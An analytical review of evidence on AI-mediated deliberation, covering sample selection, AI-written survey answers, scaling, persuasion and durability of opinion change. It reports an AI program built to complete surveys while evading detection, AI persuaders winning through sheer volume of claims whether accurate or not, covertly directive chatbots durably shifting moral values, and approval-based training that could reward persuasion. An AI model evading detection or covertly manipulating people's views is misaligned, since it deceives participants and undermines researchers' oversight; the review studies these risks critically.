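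Results from an online panel can apply to the wider population for two reasons. The treatment might affect everybody about equally, so it hardly matters who takes part. Or people might respond very differently, but in ways unrelated to whether they join panels. The first reason is more reassuring, because a researcher who relies on the second needs to know why people join.

### The case for trusting panels

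The best general evidence comes from survey experiments that researchers have run twice, once on a national sample and once on a convenience sample. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, reanalysed 27 such pairs. Most of the original experiments used a panel whose organizers recruit American adults by randomly selecting phone numbers or addresses, and provide internet access to those without it. The repeats used Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people sign up to do small tasks for money.

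Earlier work on the same pairs had found that the average effects were similar. Coppock and colleagues asked whether the match also held within 16 subgroups defined by age, education, gender, race, ideology and party. The two samples differed significantly in 59 (15%) of the 393 comparisons they could make. Chance alone would produce about 20, so some of the differences are probably real. But the two samples never showed significant effects in opposite directions. When the researchers plotted the national effects against the MTurk effects for each subgroup, the slopes ran from 0.71 to 1.01, where 1 would be a perfect match.

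The researchers also examined why the match was so good. If Republicans, for example, responded more strongly than others to a particular experiment in the national sample, that was almost no help in predicting whether they would do so on MTurk. Within each experiment, the subgroup effects were close to the overall average, and the small differences between them were mostly noise. The samples therefore seem to have matched for the reassuring reason that people responded much alike, largely regardless of who they were.

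The article's figure of 101,745 survey responses is too high. *Errata On Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018)*, a set of corrections from 2026, explains that the figure counts some survey waves several times and that the analyses use 69,599 observations. The corrections do not change any estimate or conclusion.

This is strong evidence about ordinary survey experiments, but it may not extend to AI-assisted deliberation. Coppock and colleagues studied only US residents, all online, and kept the treatment, outcome and setting the same within each pair. They explicitly reject the conclusion that any convenience sample is suitable for any treatment. In a typical survey experiment, everyone in the treated group gets the same stimulus and responds alone. A chatbot adapts to each person, so differences between people can affect the results more. In a group, the other members are part of the treatment,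 so recruiting different people changes both the sample and the treatment.

For AI mediation, the main evidence comes from Tessler and colleagues, who found that group agreement rose in their virtual citizens' assembly much as it had in their convenience cohorts. The assembly's members matched the UK population on age, gender identity, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. The researchers also got similar results when they reweighted the convenience cohorts to correct for demographic imbalance. They say they don't know whether the findings would hold outside Britain, but have "no reason to believe" that the findings depend on anything distinctive about the UK.

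Demographic imbalance therefore probably doesn't explain the main result. The assembly is a better check than the reweighting because it changed the recruitment method as well as the demographic mix. But both checks deal only with traits the researchers could measure.

The claim about the UK is weaker because it rests on the lack of a known objection. It is a reasonable starting assumption for the basic finding that people move closer together after reading a compromise text. It becomes less reasonable as the target population becomes less like Britain's, and nobody in the study could test it.

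### People who refuse to take part

Every study of deliberation leaves out the people who refuse to deliberate. Sortition doesn't solve this, since organizers can't compel anyone to serve. Neither does Coppock and colleagues' comparison, because the members of both the national panel and MTurk had agreed to answer surveys.

An invented example shows why matching on demographics isn't enough. In a public of 1,000 people, 400 are open to persuasion and 600 are not. An hour with an AI mediator moves each open person by one point on a seven-point scale and doesn't move the others. Thirty percent of the open people take part, compared with 5% of the others.

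| | Open to persuasion | Not open | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 400 | 600 | 0.4 points |
| Participants | 120 | 30 | 0.8 points |

The study's estimate is twice the true effect. If these proportions are the same for young and old, men and women, and every region, weighting the sample to match the census exactly on age, sex and region will still give an estimate of 0.8, because the effect among participants is 0.8 in every category. A lottery stratified by the same traits would have the same fault if open people were more likely to accept the invitation.

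The direction of the effect is more likely to hold in the public than its size, but it could also reverse. If the treatment moved the 600 others in the opposite direction by more than two-thirds of a point on average, the average effect on the public would be negative, even though the participants showed a clear gain. Coppock and colleagues found no opposite-signed results in 393 comparisons, which suggests that such reversals are rare among people who take surveys but is little evidence about people who don't.

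People's feelings about AI might be related to both whether they refuse to take part in a study and how they respond if they do take part. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch ran a survey experiment with 1,850 Germans in February 2025. Each respondent read about six tasks involved in running a deliberation, such as summarizing contributions or checking facts. The researchers described three tasks, chosen at random, as done by AI and the other three as done by humans. After each task, they asked how interested the respondent would be in joining such a session.

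Interest was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task, a small shift of about 15% of the standard deviation (1.98). Respondents also expected AI-run deliberation to be of lower quality. The penalty was largest among people who saw AI as risky or of little benefit, and it nearly disappeared among those with the opposite views. People were especially wary of AI that summarizes content, structures arguments or aggregates opinions, which is close to what the Habermas Machine does. They were much less wary of AI fact-checkers.

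Income and education did not significantly predict whether people wanted to take part, so weighting a sample by these would do little to correct for who stays away. Political interest and "need for cognition", which is roughly how much a person enjoys hard thinking, did predict it. Enjoying hard thinking probably also affects how someone responds to an hour of it.

A serious limitation for this purpose is that the experiment's respondents also came from an online panel, so the people least likely to agree to answer surveys are missing again. The sessions were also hypothetical. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that people might warm to AI mediation after trying it, as the satisfied British participants suggest. But people decide whether to join before trying it, so their first impression determines who takes part.

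Matching a sample to the population on demographics can miss differences in attitudes to AI. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared a nationally representative US sample from 2024 with one from Prolific, a company whose panel many academics use. The Prolific sample matched the census closely on age and sex, yet the two samples differed substantially in their attitudes to AI. A trait likely to matter can therefore stay unbalanced after the usual ones have been balanced. The comparison was of opinions rather than responses to a treatment, so it doesn't prove that treatment effects would differ.

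Some people also drop out after joining. In the self-reflection experiment, Li and colleagues recruited 1,465 people, of whom 1,173 finished in complete groups of three. They found no significant difference in dropout between the arms, which supports the comparison between the chatbot and the video but doesn't show whether the missing fifth would have responded like the rest.

Researchers could learn something about people who decline to take part by offering a much larger fee to a random subset of those they invite. People who join only for the larger fee are more like those who decline than the usual participants are. If deliberation changed their views noticeably less than it changed the usual participants' views, it would probably have an even smaller effect on people who would decline any fee.

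### Panels that lean one way

Selection also affects which disagreements a study can contain. On two of Li and colleagues' three policies, opinion among the Prolific participants was so lopsided that the researchers couldn't put a supporter and an opponent in every group. As a result, 52.8% of the groups on public broadcasting and 16.8% of those on facial recognition had no members with opposing views. If each mixed group on broadcasting had just one member from the smaller side, that side would have made up about 16% of the participants.

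This imbalance probably made the chatbot look less useful than it would be in a more divided population, because its benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed. An unrepresentative panel can therefore understate a treatment's benefit as well as overstate it.

In studies of convergence, a one-sided panel may also change the answer people converge on. The British groups tended to move toward their initial majority, so groups from a panel whose majority differs from the public's may settle on a different answer than groups drawn from the public would, even if agreement rises by the same number of points. This might not matter to a researcher who only wants to know whether mediation brings people together, but it could make the answer useless to anyone who plans to give it to an AI as a guide to human values.

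### Answers that AI wrote

Participants in these studies type their opinions, and some may use a chatbot to write them. Zulkey (2024) reported that about a third of online survey takers said they had used tools like ChatGPT to answer questions. More recent estimates range from under 1% to over 80%, depending mainly on where researchers recruit and what they count.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recorded keystrokes, copying and pasting during a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They suspected AI use if a participant copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, pasted text containing a chatbot's interface message, or admitted using AI. In the basic five-minute version, these criteria flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk.

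The 8% is four people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 2% to 19%. The researchers flagged one more person in a ten-minute version on Prolific, and nobody in a version that asked participants not to use AI. Across the three Prolific surveys, they flagged five people out of 150, or about 3%. None of the five admitted using a chatbot. The researchers could not check who had really used one, and their method would miss anyone who retyped a chatbot's answer.

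On MTurk, Xu and Malkin also tried blocking copy and paste. Suspected AI use fell to an estimated minimum of 27.5%, but 29.4% of participants gave useless answers instead, such as "yes" to an open question. Coppock and colleagues' reassuring results also came from MTurk, but they date from the 2010s, and it would be unwise to rely on them for the platform today.

Suspected AI answers were longer than the others, with a median of 31 words against 12, and closer to one another in meaning, which may be the more important finding for deliberation research. If several members of a group pasted in text like this, the AI mediator would probably find common ground easily, but it would be common ground among chatbot answers rather than among the members' own views. However, 41 of the 46 suspected AI users were on MTurk, while nearly everyone else was on Prolific, so some of the difference may be between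 the two platforms.

The lowest estimate comes from a study that Prolific paid for. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study found text probably not written by a human in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and in about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. In a test, Prolific's detection tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by humans.

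The Prolific study's results look far better than the ones that started the argument. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI program that takes surveys by itself and evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. Westwood objects that outsiders can't verify the Prolific study because the company hasn't given them access to its tool.

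Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that he has shown less than he claims. They distinguish an AI program that completes one survey when given a link from one that can open an account with a panel company, build up a believable history and evade the company's own checks. They also distinguish both from a real person who gets help with the wording. The reply deserves some caution too, since one author works for Prolific, another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply. The distinction is still useful, because the 99.8% measures what a program could do, not how many participants in any existing study were machines.

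These figures suggest that AI-written answers were a minor problem on the better panels in 2025 and a severe one on MTurk. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* quotes researchers who think careless humans do more harm, and they may well be right. But carelessness and AI use would distort a deliberation study in different ways. People who click at random mostly add noise, which makes a real effect harder to detect, while fluent, similar, agreeable paragraphs written by AI could make a group look closer to consensus than it is.

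Researchers don't always check whether online workers used AI to write their answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from online workers. Of the 44 who had noticed AI-generated responses, only five used automated detection tools, and six kept the responses in their data without special treatment. Researchers running deliberation studies should at least record when participants paste text and report how much pasting they find. A live chat, like the one Li and colleagues used, gives some protection, because it is hard to keep consulting a chatbot while two other people wait for a reply.

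### Who is missing when the target is humanity

The problems described so far arise even when the target population is one rich country. In 2026 Prolific had more than 200,000 people in its network, according to Bradley (2026), the company's chief executive. That is about one person in 40,000 worldwide. Joining the panel requires an internet connection, a suitable language and an interest in small payments, which excludes whole categories of people. This selection is the problem rather than the panel's size, since a far smaller random sample of humanity could serve very well.

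Most of the evidence on AI mediation comes from Britain and the United States, and people in most other countries are missing from it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn that the penalty they found might vary between countries, because attitudes to AI do.

Running the procedure in another country also changes more than the sample. The mediator may write less well in the local language. People may be less willing to tell a machine what they think of their government, or may find a written compromise between strangers a strange way to settle a moral question. Reweighting British data cannot reveal such differences, so researchers would have to run the procedure in the other country.

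Researchers should then examine separately whether people within each country move closer together and whether different countries move in the same direction. In the virtual assembly, the share of members who wanted Britain to try to reduce its prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and the share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%. Groups in Brazil or Indonesia might converge just as readily on the opposite answers about their own prisons and borders. Mediation's effect on agreement would then have external validity, but humanity would still have no common position to give an AI.

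People who are offline are harder to account for statistically. Weighting needs at least some participants from every category, and an online study has none from this one. Researchers can fill the gap with other people's responses only by assuming that being offline makes no difference. The national panel in Coppock and colleagues' study avoided this problem by connecting its members to the internet. The same approach could work in poorer countries if researchers lent people phones and interviewers read the statements aloud to those who can't read, although this would cost much more than an ordinary panel and change the treatment somewhat.

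Future people cannot be recruited, so `S_i` is always 0 for them, and weighting cannot correct for this because nobody knows their traits. Researchers could repeat one fixed procedure every ten years with new generations and see whether the effect stays the same, which would be some evidence about the next few generations. It would provide very little evidence about people who live centuries after a powerful AI has begun to act on what the present generation decided. Their values would depend partly on that decision, so the population the result is supposed to apply to would itself be one of the outcomes.

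## Studies of group size and of scaling up

Even if the participants represented humanity perfectly, results from the experiments' groups of three to five people might not hold for reflection among millions or billions. "Scaling up" can mean running many more small groups, putting far more people into one deliberation, or using a more capable AI model as the mediator. Researchers know a fair amount about small groups but much less about a single large deliberation or a very capable mediator.

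### How the members of a group affect its outcome

A small group's conclusion depends on who happens to be in it. Suppose 70% of a population supports a policy, 30% opposes it, and researchers draw groups of five at random. About 17% of the groups will contain no opponents, and in about 16% the opponents will be the majority. If groups drift toward their own majority, as the British groups tended to, roughly one group in six will drift the opposite way from the rest. An organiser who runs only one group can't average out this chance variation, as researchers who run hundreds can.

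Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, studied what discussion does to opinions in 21 Deliberative Polls, which gave them 2,601 pairings of a group with an issue. In a Deliberative Poll, participants get balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups, attend plenary sessions with experts, and answer the same survey before and after. The researchers put each attitude on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and measured three kinds of change:

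- Homogenization: members' attitudes become more alike. `H = s_1 − s_2`, where `s_1` and `s_2` are the standard deviations within the group before and after.
- Polarization: the group's average moves toward the end of the scale it was already nearer. `P = S × (A_2 − A_1)`, where `A_1` and `A_2` are the averages before and after, and *S* is 1 if the group starts above 0.5 and −1 if it starts below.
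- Domination: the average moves toward the starting view of the group's advantaged members, such as men or people with more education or income. `D = R × (A_2 − A_1)`, where *R* is 1 if those members start above the group's average and −1 if they start below.

Group agreement, the usual outcome measure in the Habermas Machine study, does not separate homogenization from polarization. Suppose the members of a group start with attitudes of 0.3, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7 and all finish at 0.6. The group has homogenized completely but has not polarized, because its average stayed at 0.6, and group agreement has risen from 60 points to 100. If all five members instead start at 0.6 and finish at 0.9, the group has polarized a good deal, but group agreement stays at 100.

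Luskin and colleagues care about these measures because they suggest why people changed their minds. People seek approval, avoid open disagreement and pay more attention to confident speakers. These social pressures should on average produce all three changes, while weighing arguments on their merits need not produce any of them. The researchers describe a "full-consideration" attitude, which a person would hold with unlimited information and thought. Nobody can observe it, but it is close to what Yudkowsky wants an AI to extrapolate. Weighing the merits should bring people closer together if everyday life has pushed them toward opposite extremes, but spread them out if they sit near the middle because they have never thought about the issue. A good discussion of an unfamiliar question might therefore leave a group more divided, so a rise in agreement is not a reliable measure of a study's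 success.

The 21 Deliberative Polls showed only faint homogenization, and no strong or regular polarization or domination. Average opinions moved slightly toward the middle. This is reassuring about carefully organised deliberation, but the AI experiments mostly lacked the polls' briefings and experts, and their results look somewhat different. The drift toward the initial majority in the Habermas Machine study, which Tessler and colleagues call "parallel belief updating", is closer to polarization than to the slight moderation in the Deliberative Polls.

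When an AI mediator talks to people separately, confident members can't talk over the others, but articulate people may still have an advantage. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that the model that predicts members' rankings may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. The group statement would then fit fluent writers best. The main fairness analysis of the Habermas Machine would not reveal this bias, because it compared majority with minority opinions.

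Measures of spread and averages can also miss change. If two supporters and two opponents of a policy persuade each other and swap sides, four people have changed their minds, but the standard deviation, the average and group agreement all stay the same. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion change after deliberation to the selective uptake of well-reasoned arguments, and suggests that standard polarization measures may miss the resulting patterns. This is an association, so it doesn't prove that the better arguments changed people's minds. But advocates of reflection need this kind of evidence, because it concerns the reasons for a change as well as its direction.

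### Many small groups or one large one

Members of a group influence one another, so five people who deliberated together provide less information than five who never met. Statisticians describe the overlap with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in people's answers that lies between groups rather than within them. For *n* people in groups of *m*, the number of independent people who would carry the same information about the average answer is:

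`n_effective = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)`

If ρ is 0.1, 200 people deliberating in 40 groups of five are equivalent to 200 / 1.4, or about 143, independent people. The researchers lose some precision about individuals, but they get 40 separate observations of what a group does. If the same 200 people hold a single deliberation, the researchers get one such observation, and the formula gives about 10 independent people. Even this is generous, because nobody can estimate ρ from one group.

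The Habermas Machine results illustrate how much the number of discussions matters. In the first cohort, group agreement rose by 8.6 points with a standard error of 1.9, apparently across about 290 discussions. If those discussions were roughly independent, the standard deviation of the change between discussions was about 32 points. With only 40 discussions, the standard error would be about 5 points, and a rise of 8.6 would fall short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A single discussion would give no estimate of the standard error, and the rise might be due to the mediator, one unusually persuasive critique or that morning's news.

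Testing large deliberations properly therefore requires running many of them. Twenty deliberations of 200 people with an AI mediator and twenty without would take 8,000 participants, compared with 5,734 in the whole Habermas Machine study. Fewer deliberations might be enough, since results should vary less by chance in large groups. One person who switches to the larger side adds 40 points of group agreement in a group of five but only one point in a group of 200. The experiment would be expensive, but a company or government that wants to use the procedure could afford it.

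Running more groups of five is much cheaper than running one big group, but it only gives a more precise estimate of what happens in groups of five. An organiser who wants a single conclusion would still have to combine the groups' statements or use one big group instead.

### Deliberation among hundreds

Tessler and colleagues tested groups of at most five. They write that their methods "in theory" scale to hundreds of people, since a newer model could fit a thousand opinions into its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. That removes one technical obstacle, but it doesn't show that the model would represent a thousand opinions well, or that people would respond to the statement as they did in a group of five. Someone in a group of five can look for their own point in the draft and has some reason to write a careful critique if it is missing, but someone in a group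 of a thousand has much less reason to do so.

Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that a system trained to win endorsement from large groups might produce short, bland statements, even though the statements in small groups were informative. The output is also harder to check in a large group. A person can compare a group statement with five paragraphs, but few will read a thousand to find out whether the model invented an opinion. The original system prevented exact duplicates among its candidate statements but did nothing else to make them diverse, which could matter more when a few drafts have to cover a thousand people's views.

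They suggest hierarchical aggregation. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the mediator would find common ground at each table. It would then treat each table as a single participant and look for agreement within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every level, and each step would resemble the small groups the researchers have studied. They say the approach needs testing and report no trial of it.

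Repeated aggregation can distort the result even if every step works properly. Suppose each table's statement sides with the majority of its members, and each cluster's statement sides with the majority of its tables. A view could then prevail with 216 supporters out of 1,000, six at each of six tables in each of six clusters. This is extremely unlikely if organisers assign seats at random, but much less so if they group tables by neighbourhood or language. Random seating has a different problem, since a 40% minority spread evenly across the tables would lose at every one. The Habermas Machine can write statements that include dissent, so neither result is inevitable. An experiment could easily measure whether the dissent survives three rounds of summary.

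Klingefjord and colleagues define "scalable" more ambitiously, calling a process scalable if it produces wiser values as more people take part. They ranked the values in their moral graph with PageRank, an algorithm that gives a value more credit for being voted wiser than a highly ranked value. For the question about abortion, they looked at "Informed Autonomy", the most common value among participants who said they had considered or had an abortion. As they added more participants' votes, it rose toward the top of the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes.

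This is a clever way to look for expertise without naming experts in advance, but the result concerns one value on one question and comes from 22% of 60 conversations, or about 13 people. The researchers could learn more by adding participants in many random orders and checking how often values from people with relevant experience rise. They would also need evidence that experience of a decision makes a person's values wiser, which their test assumes.

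### A more capable mediator

The third way to scale up is to keep the groups small and improve the model. In Egami and Hartman's terms, this changes the treatment, even if the rest of the procedure stays the same. A mediator much more capable than the people it serves could affect them in ways that a weak one cannot.

The best evidence about this comes from research on persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), online participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that usually lasted around 14 minutes, and then rated the position again. The researchers randomly assigned them to a human persuader, an AI persuader, or a control chat with an AI about a non-political subject, and didn't tell them whether their partner was human. The table gives the effects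 in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Effect compared with control | AI's additional effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues as a group, received about eight hours' pay for preparation, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back after training with the AI that had beaten them, but the AI still led by 4.1 points. Among people who had initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. Most of the effect faded over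 the following months.

The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' pace and message length. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters had written 54 words in about a minute and a half. The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims in each conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 experimental conditions, persuasion increased with the number of claims, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The researchers think the sheer volume of information gave the AI its advantage. This is plausible, but the restriction changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

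The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with whether people felt that their partner had "lied or made things up" (r = 0.05). People felt that they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. A participant's sense of having become better informed is therefore poor evidence that they did, which is a problem for using AI for reflection. Several deliberation studies rely on such self-reports.

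Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to persuade, so their experiment does not show that AI mediators manipulate people. The Habermas Machine's task was to find wording that a group would endorse. It also wrote fairly short statements instead of conversing, which may limit its influence. On this evidence, a chatbot that interviews people at length seems riskier than a mediator that writes them a paragraph. Limiting message length is an easy precaution, though it might not work against future models that persuade by other means.

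Mediation and persuasion are also harder to separate than the instructions suggest. Developers can train a mediator on participants' approval of its statements, but approval rises both when a statement fits people's views and when it changes them. A weak model may have little ability to change people's views, but with a stronger one, this training could reward persuasion without anybody intending it. Group agreement would rise in either case, so a higher score from a stronger model could reflect better mediation or more persuasion.

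The GPT-4 stories in Moral Graph Elicitation raise the same problem. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that the stories are open to model bias and suggest replacing them with accounts of real changes from users' own conversations. They also hope to extend the method to a superintelligence, which would propose new values and new "wiser than" links for humans to check. They argue that this could work because participants accepted other people's judgements about which values were wiser than their own, so weaker judges can evaluate moral reasoning by stronger ones. But if ordinary readers can't spot a 2026 chatbot's factual errors, their approval is a weak safeguard against mistaken values in a much more capable system.

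The 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues discusses two possible safeguards. A second AI could help people by criticising the first one's output, and people could break a large task into parts small enough to check themselves. In earlier work they cite, AI-written critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries. Researchers could also run the same deliberation with several models from different developers. If groups reach the same conclusions whichever model mediates, the choice of model is probably not determining those conclusions, unless all the models share a bias. If the conclusions change with the model, the groups' agreement is weaker evidence of what the participants value.

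### Delegating deliberation to AI representatives

Another way to involve more people is to let AI systems deliberate for them. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that does this. At the time of writing, the site had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 AI agents and 2,404 opinions, or about 17 per deliberation.

Each user's agent interviews them and keeps notes on their views. On a schedule the user sets, the agent looks through open deliberations, joins those that its notes seem to cover, and writes an opinion in the user's name. It also ranks the candidate statements and may add one of its own. The site picks a winner with the Schulze method, the voting rule that the Habermas Machine uses. When a new statement arrives, the site places it in the middle of every earlier agent's ranking until that agent updates its list. Until then, its position depends partly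 on this default rather than on a judgement about its content.

Users can correct anything their agents do but rarely need to be present, so the system saves human attention. When users are absent, an agent can fill the gaps in its notes with whatever its underlying model tends to produce. Low and colleagues scored the similarity of opinions within each deliberation, where a score of 1 means two opinions have the same meaning. Opinions that agents wrote unprompted averaged 0.745, while those that followed an interview on the specific topic were more varied, averaging 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions opened with the same words. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions.

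The size of the difference is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who choose to be interviewed may have more distinctive views. The pattern is still worrying. Delegation could create the same false consensus as pasting a chatbot's answers into a survey, which the previous section described, even when users have done nothing wrong.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of combining opinions into one statement, using ten deliberations and two AI judges. The judges rated how well each statement represented the agents and how specific it was as a policy. The site's own method did best on representation, but the two judges gave it only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for specificity. They gave 3.9 and 2.9 to a single model that the researchers had told to be specific. This fits the concern that broad agreement produces vague statements. However, how much representation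 the specific statements give up depends heavily on the judge. When asked whether the specific statements or a baseline better represented the agents, one judge preferred the specific statements in 26% of the clear cases and the other in 87%.

The evaluation left out the users' own judgement. A direct test would have users write their opinion on a topic before seeing their agent's version, and then check whether their agent had come closer to it than another user's agent had. Low and colleagues also say that they cannot tell whether delegation changes the views of the people represented. Someone might reconsider after reading the winning statement, but the platform had no way to separate this from the effect of a news story or the passage of time. This question is central for a reflection procedure, because if the agents do all the deliberating, the users' values may not change, and the output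 is then a poll of what the agents' notes contain.

### Effects that shrink outside paid sessions

Habermolt also gives limited evidence of what people do when nobody pays them to complete each step. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only eight had ever revised one. In the Habermas Machine experiments, critiques were part of the procedure and improved the statements. Hardly anyone might submit critiques in a public version, even if they had the opportunity.

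An effect can shrink at scale when fewer people complete the procedure, even if it works as well as ever for those who do. Suppose a session raises group agreement by 8 points in groups that finish and has no effect on the others. If one group in four finishes, the average rise is 2 points. In a study of persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that sustained conversations like the ones they studied are hard to reproduce outside paid surveys.

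Effects can also shrink because the first estimates were too high. Suppose the true effect is 4 points and a study's standard error is 3. Only estimates of about 5.9 points or more will be statistically significant in the expected direction. If journals publish only those, every published figure will overstate the true effect by at least nearly half. The main Habermas Machine result is less likely than most to be inflated in this way, since group agreement rose significantly in all three cohorts and again in the citizens' assembly. But the same team ran all of these studies, using the same software and paying participants. An organiser planning a public version could invite a random half of a town's residents to take part without payment, then survey both halves, including the people who ignored the invitation.

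## Follow-up studies of whether changed views last

Effects can also shrink over time. The experiments with AI mediators recorded people's views soon after a session, when someone who has revised a value may well give the same answer as someone still influenced by a pleasant conversation. A later survey could help distinguish the two, but none of the main experiments included one.

### Session length and delay

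A longer session gives people more chance to learn and argue. To see how much of the change lasts once people have gone back to their usual news and friends, researchers have to wait longer after the session before asking again. The virtual citizens' assembly ran for three weeks, for example, but its members gave their final rating on each question the day they discussed it.

Opinions drift even without deliberation, so a follow-up needs a control group that answers the same surveys. The share of an effect that remains is then:

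`retained share = [(D_3 − D_1) − (K_3 − K_1)] / [(D_2 − D_1) − (K_2 − K_1)]`

*D* is the average among people who deliberated, and *K* is the average in the control group. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 mark measurements taken before the session, right after it, and at the follow-up. Suppose support for a policy among deliberators goes from 40% to 60% and then back to 52%, while in the control group it stays at 40% and later rises to 44%. Subtracting the control group's 4-point rise from the deliberators' remaining 12-point gain leaves 8 of the original 20 points, so the retained share is 40%. Without the control group, it would seem to be 60%.

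Drop-out can make changed views look more durable than they are, because people who were unimpressed by the experiment may be less willing to answer another survey. For a conservative estimate, researchers can recalculate the result as if everyone who dropped out had returned to their original view.

### A shift that faded by the next task

*Deflecting the Value Compass*, which randomly assigned 200 American adults to a chatbot or a fixed AI-written text, has the shortest delay. Participants gave written advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner would rather stay. After each, they read short descriptions of people with various priorities and rated how similar each person was to themselves. Only the second dilemma involved AI. The chatbots, versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, were instructed to help people reason without recommending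 anything or advocating any values.

After the chats, participants gave personal interests more weight relative to social ones than people who had read the fixed text did. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, depending on the chatbot, and came mainly from "self-enhancement", which covers values such as achievement and power. After the third dilemma, the differences were close to zero and no longer statistically significant. That last phase took about six minutes. The median participant finished the whole session in under half an hour, and nobody dropped out.

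"Temporary" is a fair description, since scores fell significantly in all three chatbot groups. But rising scores in the comparison group accounted for about a third of the narrowing of the gap. The groups were also small, and judging by the precision the researchers report for comparisons between chatbots, a remaining shift of 0.2 or 0.3 points would be hard to rule out.

The third dilemma was new, so the experiment can't separate the effect of time from the effect of changing the subject. The shift may have faded, or it may have applied only to the dilemma that people discussed with the chatbot. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving some participants the new dilemma and others an unrelated puzzle that takes equally long, then asking the second group about the original dilemma again.

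At the last measurement, but not before, people who had used a chatbot had become more alike, compared with the control group, in how strongly they ranked some values above others, though not in which values they put first. An immediate survey would have detected the shift toward personal interests but not this convergence.

The Habermas Machine's effect probably lasts a little longer. Participants re-rated their positions only at the end, so they returned to the first question after roughly half an hour on other subjects. Tessler and colleagues could check whether group agreement rose less on the first question than on the third. A clear difference would suggest that the effect was already fading within the hour.

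### Conversations with effects weeks or months later

An even shorter conversation can have a much more durable effect. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds that took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked to the AI about a neutral topic.

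In the first of two studies, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers surveyed participants again after ten days and two months and found no significant change since the conversation. The 95% confidence interval at two months excludes a loss of more than about 2.3 points, so nearly all of the effect seems to have lasted. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. When the researchers assumed that these participants had all returned to their original belief, the estimated effect was still 12.7 points.

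These figures come from the original analysis, which contained errors. As Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the journal *Science* flagged the article because the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently. The researchers say a reanalysis supports their findings, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In September 2026 they posted corrected data with 748 participants in the first study and 1,346 in the second. The abstract of that dataset, Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, still reports a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. The exact numbers may have changed slightly, and an independent check would be welcome, but the main result doesn't seem to depend on the errors.

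The result may not carry over to values. Conspiracy theories are factual claims, such as that a government staged an attack, and someone who learns why a piece of evidence for one is wrong has a reason to keep rejecting it. Changes in political positions may be less stable. In Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiment, most of the effect on policy views faded within months. One possible reason is that people keep hearing the other side of a policy debate but don't keep hearing the case for a conspiracy theory they have dropped.

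Some short exercises have lasting effects on moral views. *Deflecting the Value Compass* reports that in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, five-minute chats with a covertly directive chatbot shifted people's moral ratings and the shift was still present two weeks later, while neutral chats had no effect. *Deflecting the Value Compass* also cites an older 30-minute intervention on values that had a detectable effect four weeks later.

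Among these chatbot experiments, the changes known to have lasted came from systems instructed to produce them, while the change from a system instructed to stay neutral had disappeared by the next task. There are too few studies to call this a rule, and they measured different things. But a developer who tuned a reflection chatbot for lasting effects could easily end up with one that persuades.

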